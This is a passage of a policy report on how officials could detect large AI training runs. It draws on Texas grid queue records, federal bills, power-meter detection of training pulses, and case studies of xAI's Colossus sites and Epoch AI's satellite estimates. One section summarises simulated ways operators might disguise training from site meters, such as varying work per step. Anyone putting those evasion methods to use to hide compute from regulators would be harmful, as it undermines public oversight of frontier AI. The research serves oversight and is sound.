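| Request | Utility and ERCOT | Place, power demand, planned date, backup generators | The applicant | Totals only |
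| Studies | Utility and ERCOT | Power available and grid upgrades needed | The applicant | Totals only |
| Agreement | Utility and customer | Contracted peak, payments, building schedule | The company that signs | Normally not |
| Energization | Utility and ERCOT | Date of connection and approved load | The connected customer | Totals only |
| Metered use | Utility, retailer and ERCOT | Electricity used in each 15-minute block | The account holder | No |

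Officials can use these records to learn early that a large site is coming and to work out the maximum number of chips its grid connection could support. The records don't have to list the chips or name a tenant. If Amazon built a campus for Anthropic in Texas, all the filings could be in the name of Amazon or a subsidiary.

### A queue five times the size of the grid

Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid had passed 474 gigawatts by August 2026, about 90% of them for data centers. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by the energy policy group Life:Powered, puts that total at roughly five times the grid's record peak demand. The queue held 56 gigawatts in 2024 and 205 in October 2025, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* (2025).

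Most of the requested capacity will not be built soon. Data centers had requested around 427 gigawatts, enough to supply more than 400 campuses the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle. Life:Powered cites estimates by the property company Cushman & Wakefield that Texas had about 3.4 gigawatts of data centers in operation and another 4.7 under construction, which together equal about 2% of the amount requested.

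A developer that is unsure where it can get power has good reason to apply in several places and build in one. It may also ask for more power than it needs, since it would have to rejoin the queue to expand. Other applicants hope to secure a connection and sell the site. The financial security required for Batch Zero makes all this more expensive, but a large company could still afford to hold several places in the queue. The security for a one-gigawatt campus is $50 million, about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4.

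ERCOT excluded more than half of the requests in its first attempt to sort them. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that ERCOT had approved 362 projects for Batch Zero, totaling 191.8 gigawatts, and excluded 373 others, totaling more than 300 gigawatts. The figures were preliminary because some applicants disputed their exclusion. The approved projects alone requested about twice as much power as the state had ever used at once.

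An inflated list is a nuisance but still useful for finding training sites, because officials can strike out projects that have no land, permits or construction work. Sites that never joined the queue are a bigger problem, because they don't appear on the list.

### The audit of August 2026

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the Texas grid and paused connections for some large ones until the audit was finished. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT sent its survey to 247 data centers requesting at least 75 megawatts and 214 requesting between 25 and 75. Including the smaller group was useful for finding training runs because 25 megawatts of H100s could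 reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

By December 3, 95% of the projects had answered, a higher response rate than the EU got in the first round of its energy reporting. The threat to withhold power probably helped. Officials could use the answers on ownership to identify the parent company behind an obscure project subsidiary. But ERCOT's headings covered only financial assistance, power self-sufficiency, water and cooling, community impact and ownership, not tenants, chips or computing work.

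Very little of this will become public. ERCOT originally promised to publish only combined results, then asked more than 400 projects for permission to release their energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Six had agreed by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought companies were worried about revealing exact locations and offered to publish only the county. It planned to release the answers of willing companies in January, without naming those that refused.

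ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December 10 and present its findings to the commission on December 17, so no results were available in early December. The Texas authorities can use the confidential answers in any case. A federal agency would have to get them from Texas or ask the companies the same questions.

The survey also covers only one point in time. In July, the commission and ERCOT recommended that the legislature consider new powers over data center registration and reporting, according to Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. A permanent register could be kept up to date and could include sites that generate their own electricity.

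### Sites with their own power

A data center that generates all its electricity on site does not have to join the queue. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that the governor's pause did not apply to such sites, to those already approved, or to the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. On-site generation becomes more attractive as grid connections take more time and money. Mondaq's article on Batch Zero advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start up without going through ERCOT.

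A site can also take only part of its power from the grid. If a 130-megawatt data center had 70 megawatts of its own gas turbines and requested 60 from the grid, its request would put it in ERCOT's medium category. An official who estimated the number of chips from the request alone would underestimate it by more than half. Turbines usually need air permits, as xAI's did in Memphis, but a different agency keeps those records.

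### Federal records and bills

No federal agency has a national list like the one in Texas. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. Common rules would make filings in different states easier to compare, but the commission has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas. The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, has been piloting a survey of data centers' energy use. Such a survey can improve demand forecasts without collecting information about who is using the chips.

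Two bills would go further. S.5054, the companion to Senator Warner's bill, covers data centers of at least 25 megawatts. H.R. 9183, introduced in June 2026, has a threshold of 50 megawatts and would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish them except for confidential business information. It also covers a "connected group" of facilities, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a linked campus into 40-megawatt buildings. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the EPA could fine an operator only once its report was six months late.

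S.5054 would be more useful for finding new sites, because it has the lower threshold and requires notice before a site opens. An annual report under H.R. 9183 might arrive a year after a training run, and would describe the run's environmental effects rather than the run itself. Neither bill had become law by the start of December, and both would lapse when the new Congress convened in January unless members reintroduced them.

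### Why training makes a site's load pulse

Filings describe a site's planned or total demand, whereas a fast power meter could detect the regular power swings of pre-training. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues attribute these swings to chips using much more power when they calculate than when they exchange results. When tens of thousands of chips switch between the two together, the whole site's load rises and falls.

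Each cycle of calculation and synchronization lasts about a second. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), published measurements suggest that calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle and that power falls by around 30% while the chips synchronize. The power draw of a job that peaks at 100 megawatts would then drop by around 30 megawatts about once a second. This figure is an extrapolation, because operators keep most measurements of whole sites private. On a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, the cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for.

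Ardestani and colleagues describe the problem at a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips in five buildings. When one pre-training job occupied most of the chips, the swings in power draw added up across the site and were large enough to threaten the grid and possibly damage equipment. Their remedy gives a rough idea of the size of the swings, since it can add up to 800 watts of artificial load per chip, or 66 megawatts if every chip used all of it at once.

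Grid engineers worry about these swings because power stations cannot change their output fast enough to match them. NVIDIA says that generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) warns that regular pulses in demand could also make generators oscillate against each other if they matched the grid's natural frequency of oscillation. That study also had to use modelled loads because real data was not available.

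### What smoothing and other work do to the signal

Meta's remedy runs dummy calculations during the low points of the power cycle. The engineers report that it removed the training pulses from the site's load completely, reduced performance by less than 3% and could be switched on with a single setting. NVIDIA has built similar features into the GB200, including a minimum power level and limits on how fast the draw can change. An on-site battery could have the same effect by charging in the low phases and discharging in the high ones.

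All these measures have a legitimate purpose, so an inspector could not treat them as a sign of concealment. If grid operators start requiring them, a steady load may become normal for honest developers too.

Mixed workloads also make the load harder to interpret. Power use rises and falls at different times in separate jobs, so the swings partly cancel out. The combined swing of 100 equal, unrelated jobs is about ten times that of one job, not 100 times. Some inference is regular enough to look like training, particularly when a company runs a model over a large batch of stored questions. Training that uses reinforcement learning can be mistaken for inference.

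### A simulated test

Kimpson and colleagues have tested whether a meter outside an operator's control could detect hidden training, but only on simulated power data. In their model, a data center either runs the inference it has declared or secretly replaces it with a large training job. In both cases, a few smaller training jobs continue in the background.

Their detector looks for a pulse whose speed drifts slowly, as it does in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the load varies at each of 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Then it finds the path through the segments that gives the highest score:

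V = (sum of L − sum of J) / 36.

L is the height of the signal above the typical level in that segment, on a logarithmic scale, and J is the number of frequency steps the path jumps from one segment to the next. Training produces a strong signal whose frequency changes little, so V is high. Inference produces scattered peaks, and connecting them takes many jumps. One recording of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

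The detector found at least 96% of openly conducted training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without the large run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs whose pulse drifted moderately. Mixing in other work did little to hide a run, as the detector still found every run when the main job's share of the workload's peak power fell to 20%.

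The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Texas's 15-minute readings are 1,800 times too slow, and Meta's system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds. Grid operators already use suitable instruments, which take 30 or more readings a second to watch for oscillations. A government would need one that measured only the data center, and would have to stop the data center's operator from tampering with it.

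Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings but largely failed under longer observation. Repeating a five-minute test with a 1% false-alarm rate all day would produce about three false alarms at a site with no training run, so the researchers combined the results and kept the false-alarm rate for the whole observation to about 0.1%. This method detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day.

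In an experiment with a very small language model, this disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The increase might be different for a frontier model, and an operator with Meta's smoothing software might not need the disguise. The detector still worked when simulated operators raised the power level between calculations, which is roughly what Meta's software does, but nobody has published a test of it on a real site's load, with or without smoothing. The researchers did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest measuring between the battery and the chips, which would require access inside the site.

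Tests on real chips have taken measurements much closer to the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite one test in which a probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, and another in which readings from the chips themselves did so with 98.2% accuracy. The second method's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Both methods need access to the hardware, which is much harder to arrange than a meter on the incoming cable.

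If a site meter worked as well in practice as in the simulation, officials could learn of an undisguised pre-training run within minutes of its start. They would know that a large, regular job was running at the site, but they would still have to ask whose it was and how much computation it had used. Total energy use gives only a loose limit on computation when the operator is trying to mislead them.

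## xAI's Colossus in Memphis as a test of public records

An official with no meter at a site and no power to question its owner would have to rely on permits, utility decisions, court papers and company announcements. There are unusually many of these documents for xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, so they are a good test of what an outsider could have learned and when.

### The first site

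xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis. Sizzltek Wiki's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, dates the choice of the building to March 2024 and the start of construction to immediately afterwards. The first change visible from above was a new road on April 24, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project to the city on June 5 in a press release, *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024). The release named xAI, described the building as a former factory and called the project the world's largest supercomputer. It listed the bodies that still had to approve the project, including the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company.

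An official who read it would have known the owner and the purpose, but probably not the schedule. In May, the business publication The Information had reported that the supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) corrected that date on June 17, citing an unnamed source who expected the supercomputer to be ready eight to 12 months sooner.

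Musk announced in July 2024 that training had begun, but that date is hard to confirm. gentic.news, a minor website, also puts the first training run in July, 122 days after construction started. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says the first cluster was brought online in 122 days, but gives no start or end date. Counting back 122 days from July puts the start of construction in March, which fits the wiki's account, but counting forward from the new road puts the first training run on August 24.

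Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. xAI most likely started training in July on part of the cluster and had all of it working around the end of August. At 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations, so the July announcement may not have marked the start of a frontier run.

The table dates each record relative to the claimed start of training. It gives a range because training could have begun on any day in July. Saad (2024) reported the TVA decision in *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*. The turbine entries come from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the project in court.

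| Date | Record | What it showed | Time from the claimed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | Satellite image | A new road beside an old factory | 68–98 days before |
| June 5, 2024 | Chamber's announcement | The site, its owner and its purpose | 26–56 days before |
| August 1, 2024 | Request for turbine permits | The county had none on file | 1–31 days after, plus the wait for a reply |
| November 7, 2024 | TVA's approval | 150 megawatts of grid power | 99–129 days after |
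| January 2025 | Air permit application | 15 gas turbines | 154–214 days after |
| April 9, 2025 | Aerial photographs | 35 gas turbines | 252–282 days after |
| July 2, 2025 | Air permit | 15 gas turbines | 336–366 days after |

The press release gave officials at least 26 days' notice, but every formal approval came months too late to give any. A 29-day run on all 100,000 chips starting on September 2 would have ended five weeks before the TVA vote. The air permit came the same month xAI released Grok 4, so any training for that model at Colossus was over or nearly over by then.

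### What the power records revealed

West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* reported that the TVA's board had to approve the supply only because it exceeded 100 megawatts. A site just below that limit could hold about 77,000 H100s and perform 10^26 operations in 38 days without a board vote. The same article reported that Colossus was already online and running on temporary gas turbines, so the approval date was a poor guide to when training took place.

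The amount of power was more informative. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 150 megawatts would supply about 115,000 H100s, close to the 100,000 that Epoch AI estimates were there in September. The power request no longer matched xAI's plans after December 4, 2024, when the company announced an expansion to more than a million chips, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was still working to meet the company's first request at the time.

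In a 2025 update, MLGW wrote that it and the TVA had studied a second request for 150 megawatts, and that xAI was paying for a second substation, which was under construction. The TVA's board had not yet decided on the request. MLGW expected to supply 300 megawatts in total by December 2025, and xAI had agreed to use less grid power when demand was high.

An official could have combined these figures with xAI's own statements. By February 17, 2025, the company claimed to have 200,000 chips and to be running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment needed 278 megawatts. Only 150 megawatts had been approved from the grid, so at least 128 would have had to come from another source when all the chips were in use. That source was probably on-site turbines, and the county had not yet issued a permit for any.

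### Confidentiality agreements

The utility knew about the project before the public did. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) found that utility officials briefed on the project had signed nondisclosure agreements. The June announcement surprised members of the City Council and environmental agencies. SELC adds that local officials had negotiated with the company behind closed doors for months.

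These agreements did not hide Colossus for long, because the company wanted publicity once it had secured the site. They mainly limited advance notice to a few weeks, although people in Memphis had known about the project for months. A company that wanted to stay unknown could ask for the same promises and not hold a press conference.

The TVA, a federal corporation, had to consider an AI company's request for 150 megawatts, so part of the federal government had a strong clue about the site well before the November vote. Nothing in the public record suggests that the TVA had any duty to tell an agency concerned with AI.

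### Counting the turbines

xAI's air permit application of January 2025 covered 15 turbines. SELC then arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, an organization that flies over environmental sites, and photographed 35. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* argued that so many turbines made the site a major source of pollution, which needed a stricter kind of permit. SELC's timeline gives April 9 as the date of the photographs, but the NAACP, a civil rights organization that SELC represents, dates them to March. The flight was probably in March and the release in April.

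Memphis Mayor Paul Young replied that xAI had told him it was operating only 15 of the turbines. SELC and SouthWings checked this claim on a second flight with a thermal camera. SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reported that 33 of the 35 were giving off significant heat.

| Measure | Number of turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared in the permit application | 15 | xAI's own figure, January 2025 |
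| Present | 35 | Aerial photographs, March or April 2025 |
| Said to be running | 15 | xAI's statement, relayed by the mayor |
| Giving off significant heat | 33 | Thermal images, April 2025 |

SELC had an interest in a high count because it was preparing a legal case. But turbines are large enough for anyone to count in a photograph, and county officials could have checked the number by visiting. The thermal images are slightly weaker evidence because they recorded a single moment, days after the mayor spoke, and xAI might have switched on more turbines in between. They also showed that the turbines were hot but did not show how much electricity they were producing.

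An official who trusted the paperwork would have missed 20 of the 35 turbines, and any estimate of the number of chips based on that count would have been wrong too. The county health department did not object because it accepted that temporary turbines did not need a permit. SELC says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025, and the county approved the remaining 15 on July 2. In December, a local board dismissed SELC's appeal as moot. The following month, according to SELC, the EPA stated that even portable turbines require permits.

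Air pollution provided weaker evidence. A study based on NASA data, reported by TIME in August 2025, found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. An increase that small would not have led anyone to a data center they did not already know about, and the result came a year after training began.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven power plant

On March 7, 2025, xAI announced in the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Expansion follows December announcement of supercomputer growth and tech partnership ecosystem* that it had bought a second property, with a million square feet of space. The building, in the Whitehaven district, became Colossus 2. There were no public details of how xAI would power it.

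On July 16, MZX Tech, an affiliate of xAI, bought a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Cleanview, the plant sends electricity to the Memphis buildings through medium-voltage lines, and the company also has a former warehouse in Southaven. An official who searched only Tennessee's permits would have found a huge data center with no obvious source of power. Searching Mississippi's property records for "xAI" would also have missed the plant, because the buyer was MZX Tech.

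It is unclear when xAI started training at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* concludes that the first cluster was online by October 19, 2025. The next table uses that date, which is probably close to the earliest a large run could have begun.

| Date | Record | What it showed | Time from October 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2025 | Chamber's announcement | xAI had bought the building | 226 days before |
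| July 16, 2025 | Sale of the power plant | MZX Tech was the buyer | 95 days before |
| November 2025 | Neighbors' noise complaints | Turbines were running | 13–42 days after |
| January 14, 2026 | Air permit application | Plans for 41 turbines | 87 days after |
| March 10, 2026 | Air permit | Approval for 41 turbines | 142 days after |
| April 14, 2026 | NAACP lawsuit | At least 27 turbines on site | 177 days after |
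| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX's securities filing | Chips, power and a model in training | 213 days after |

Mississippi's environmental regulator had known about the turbines since at least July 2025, when it wrote that it understood they were "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer. It therefore did not require permits before xAI installed them. According to SELC, the neighbors' complaints in November were the first public sign that the turbines were running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later showed thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running.

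In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its rules (Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). The complaint contained better data than the permits. It alleged that the turbines were installed between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and that the 27 on site on April 7 had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The court has not yet tested these allegations.

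The number of turbines kept rising: Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports 59 in July, and Infobae's *Avanza la demanda contra xAI de Elon Musk por contaminar* (2026) reports 69 in October. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year. Mississippi's regulator allowed some of the temporary turbines to run for another five months. The permit for 41 turbines was therefore a poor guide to how many were on the site at any time.

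### The court rulings

In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to end the NAACP's lawsuit. It argued that Mississippi had already decided no permit was needed, and that such suits could threaten energy independence and national security. Infobae, citing Mississippi Today, reports that the department called the facility a national security matter of the first order, pointing to its use in training xAI's Grok chatbot.

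On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit, finding that the Clean Air Act did not allow it to dismiss a citizen's suit on its own authority. An appeals court had already declined to pause the case, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from Mississippi's permit rules. She had not yet ruled on the emergency order that the NAACP requested in May to stop the unpermitted pollution, which Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* describes.

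If the October 30 ruling stands, companies in Mississippi will no longer be able to avoid applying for a permit by putting generating equipment on trailers, and officials could learn of on-site generation before it starts. The public record in Southaven also depended heavily on private plaintiffs. Had the Justice Department succeeded in ending their lawsuit, the most detailed public account of the power plant would have ended too.

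### Estimates of capacity

For Colossus 2, Epoch AI estimates 239 megawatts of power for computing equipment in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June. It based these figures on satellite images of cooling equipment, company disclosures and drone images. The 495 megawatts of turbines in the NAACP's complaint are weaker support for the April estimate than the close match suggests. Cooling also needs electricity, and an operator normally keeps some turbines in reserve, so 495 megawatts of turbines would not be enough to run 490 megawatts of computing without grid power.

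Epoch AI still listed the site at 946 megawatts in November, while another of its pages has put it at 1,246. The 300-megawatt difference is nearly as large as all of Colossus 1. Public evidence showed that Colossus 2 was among the world's largest data centers, but it left a wide margin of error on the number of chips.

### What the securities filings added

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to describe its business to investors in detail before such a sale, so SpaceX published a registration statement on May 20 and an amended version on June 1.

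Willison (2026) quotes the May version as referring to "Grok 5, which is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". No permit, power contract or lawsuit in the case had named both a model in training and its training site. The amended version repeats that Colossus 2 was being used to train the company's next models, including Grok 5.

SpaceX also said that its second cluster at the site contained 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, had 220 megawatts of computing power, and took 64 days to bring online. The next phase would add at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI used these numbers to check its estimates and matched the first cluster to about 110,000 GB200 processors.

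Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so a company has good reason to be careful. But SpaceX also had a reason to make its AI business sound impressive, and "currently being trained" could describe anything from early preparation to the final weeks of a run. The document did not give a start date, the amount of computation or the number of chips in use.

Officials who waited for the filing could have learned of the Grok 5 run as much as 213 days late, counting from October 19, or only days late if SpaceX started the run just before it filed. SpaceX filed when it did because it was about to sell shares, so officials cannot count on similar timing again. By April 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 556,000 H100s, enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 26 days at 40% utilization. A run that short can begin and end between two quarterly reports to investors.

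### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported that the site held more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and would give Anthropic 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. Musk said that SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2. Because both companies confirmed the deal, it is a good test of whether records of a building can show that its user has changed.

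Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site by June 1, but an image from June 15 showed no major change since February except some solar panels. The factory, substations and cooling towers were the same, so an official relying on overhead images would have continued to attribute the site's work to xAI.

Only the companies' own statements revealed the change. If they had kept the lease secret, the first trace would have been SpaceX's filing two weeks later, which SpaceX made only because it was selling shares. Two private companies could have made the same deal and left nothing in the public record.

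The May 6 announcement was also incomplete. SpaceX's filing showed that the agreements covered capacity at both sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic's share-sale documents put the maximum value at $84.5 billion, about twice the minimum implied by SpaceX's figures. The higher maximum could mean that Anthropic has an option on more chips, but an official cannot determine from the price alone how many it is using. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so the user of the sites could change again within about three months.

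The purpose of the work at Colossus 1 probably changed as well. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic saying the extra chips would improve capacity for subscribers to its Claude chatbot, which suggests they would be used for inference. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers. Those problems would have made Colossus 1 less useful for a training run spanning several sites, but not for one confined to Colossus 1. Its chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days, and Anthropic has not publicly promised to avoid training there.

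Colossus 2 is harder still, because several customers may share it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's AI division as users. *SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis by robonomics, reports that SpaceX also agreed in June to rent computing capacity to Google for $920 million a month from October. It estimates that Google and Anthropic together lease about 205,000 of the site's 550,000 chips. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports another contract, worth $150 million a month, with the developer Reflection AI. These contracts show who is paying SpaceX, but the division of chips among the customers is an outsider's guess.

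### Answers to the four questions

By early December 2026, an official using only public information could have answered the four questions as follows.

| Question | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Yes, with public notice from June 2024 | Yes, with public notice from March 2025 |
| What chips does it hold? | More than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several types | Probably 440,000 or more recent Nvidia chips |
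| Who is using them? | Anthropic, since about June 2026 | SpaceX, Anthropic and others, in unknown shares |
| Are they training a frontier model? | Probably serving customers, but no record rules out training | Yes in May 2026, when SpaceX named Grok 5, but unknown since |

The Southaven power plant is not a computing site, so only the first question applies to it, and the turbine counts and permits are enough to answer it well. Cleanview lists xAI's former warehouse in Southaven as part of the campus, but the records above do not separate its chips or users from those of the Memphis buildings.

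The answers get worse with each question. Buildings and turbines are easy to see, and neighbors complain about them. Chip counts come mostly from the company, with physical evidence as a check. The last two answers come almost entirely from what SpaceX and its customers chose, or needed, to tell investors and the public.

### How typical Memphis is

Musk seeks attention more eagerly than most developers. xAI announced its first site at a press conference, boasted about the number of chips and published the construction time. Another company could build under a subsidiary's name and say nothing, and officials would then have to recognize the project from routine paperwork.

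The turbines also made the Memphis site easier to investigate. They were noisy, hot and visible from the air, and they led to permit applications, public hearings and a lawsuit. A data center that drew all its power from the grid would have no turbines to count, and in a state like Texas its connection request would normally stay confidential.

In another respect, Memphis was a harder test than usual, because xAI built so quickly. SpaceX says Colossus 1 took 122 days and the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. xAI saved time by using existing buildings and temporary turbines, and the permits came later than the chips. A conventional project would usually wait for its grid connection, so its records would predate the first training run, perhaps by a year or more.

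Colossus can't be used to estimate what share of all training sites public records would reveal, because anyone who studies it already knows that it exists. Its records are more useful for showing the limits of the method. Despite the site's famous owner, hostile neighbors, two lawsuits and a share sale, outsiders learned that Grok 5 was in training only when SpaceX told them.

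## Satellite imagery and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers

Few data centers attract as much publicity as Colossus, but commercial satellites can photograph any large one because it has to stand in the open. Epoch AI combines such images with permits and company statements in a public catalogue of AI data centers. At the end of November 2026, the catalogue listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. A government could buy the same images and start from the catalogue, because Epoch AI publishes its calculations for each site.

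### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a data center usually starts with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another organization's database rather than a satellite image. The New York Times, for example, alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also reveal others, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site.

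Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Chinese substations are harder to recognize because they are often indoors, though the cables still come out of the building. If Epoch AI can't determine the location from the images, it searches for documents that give an address, such as permits.

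Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to date land clearing and new roofs. These images are coarse, but they are frequent enough that a government that checked them regularly could notice a new construction site within days or weeks, clouds permitting. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI buys these from an archive or pays for a satellite to photograph the site.

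### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power a building can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

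IT power is the power available to servers, networking and storage. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the peak power of the whole facility, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which provides a check. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so

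144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts,

less than 1% above the model's figure. With a facility multiplier of 1.2, the building's IT power would be somewhere between 175 and 210 megawatts.

Epoch AI has found only two known cooling capacities to check its model against, and the model matched both almost perfectly. Where it had another reference figure, such as a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the reference data to tune it. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 71 and 140.

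Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. A government that wanted to repeat the work would need to train its own analysts.

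Air permits offer a second way to estimate power, because they list the number and size of a site's backup generators. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

The final step, converting power to a number of chips, often requires an assumption about which chips the data center contains. If no company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. This assumption can greatly affect the result. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on November 6, 2026, the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, was cut from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Most of the change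 came from a different mix of chips.

### Abilene, building by building

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings of chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, some from direct reports and others from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that is IT power, enough for some 50,000 recent Nvidia chips at about two kilowatts each. Each chip has the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s, so one building is equivalent to about 127,000 H100s and all eight to just over a million.

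The images recorded the construction well, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also relies on other evidence to date the start of operations.

| Buildings | Estimated to be operational | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | Finished exterior, neatly parked cars and company announcements |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
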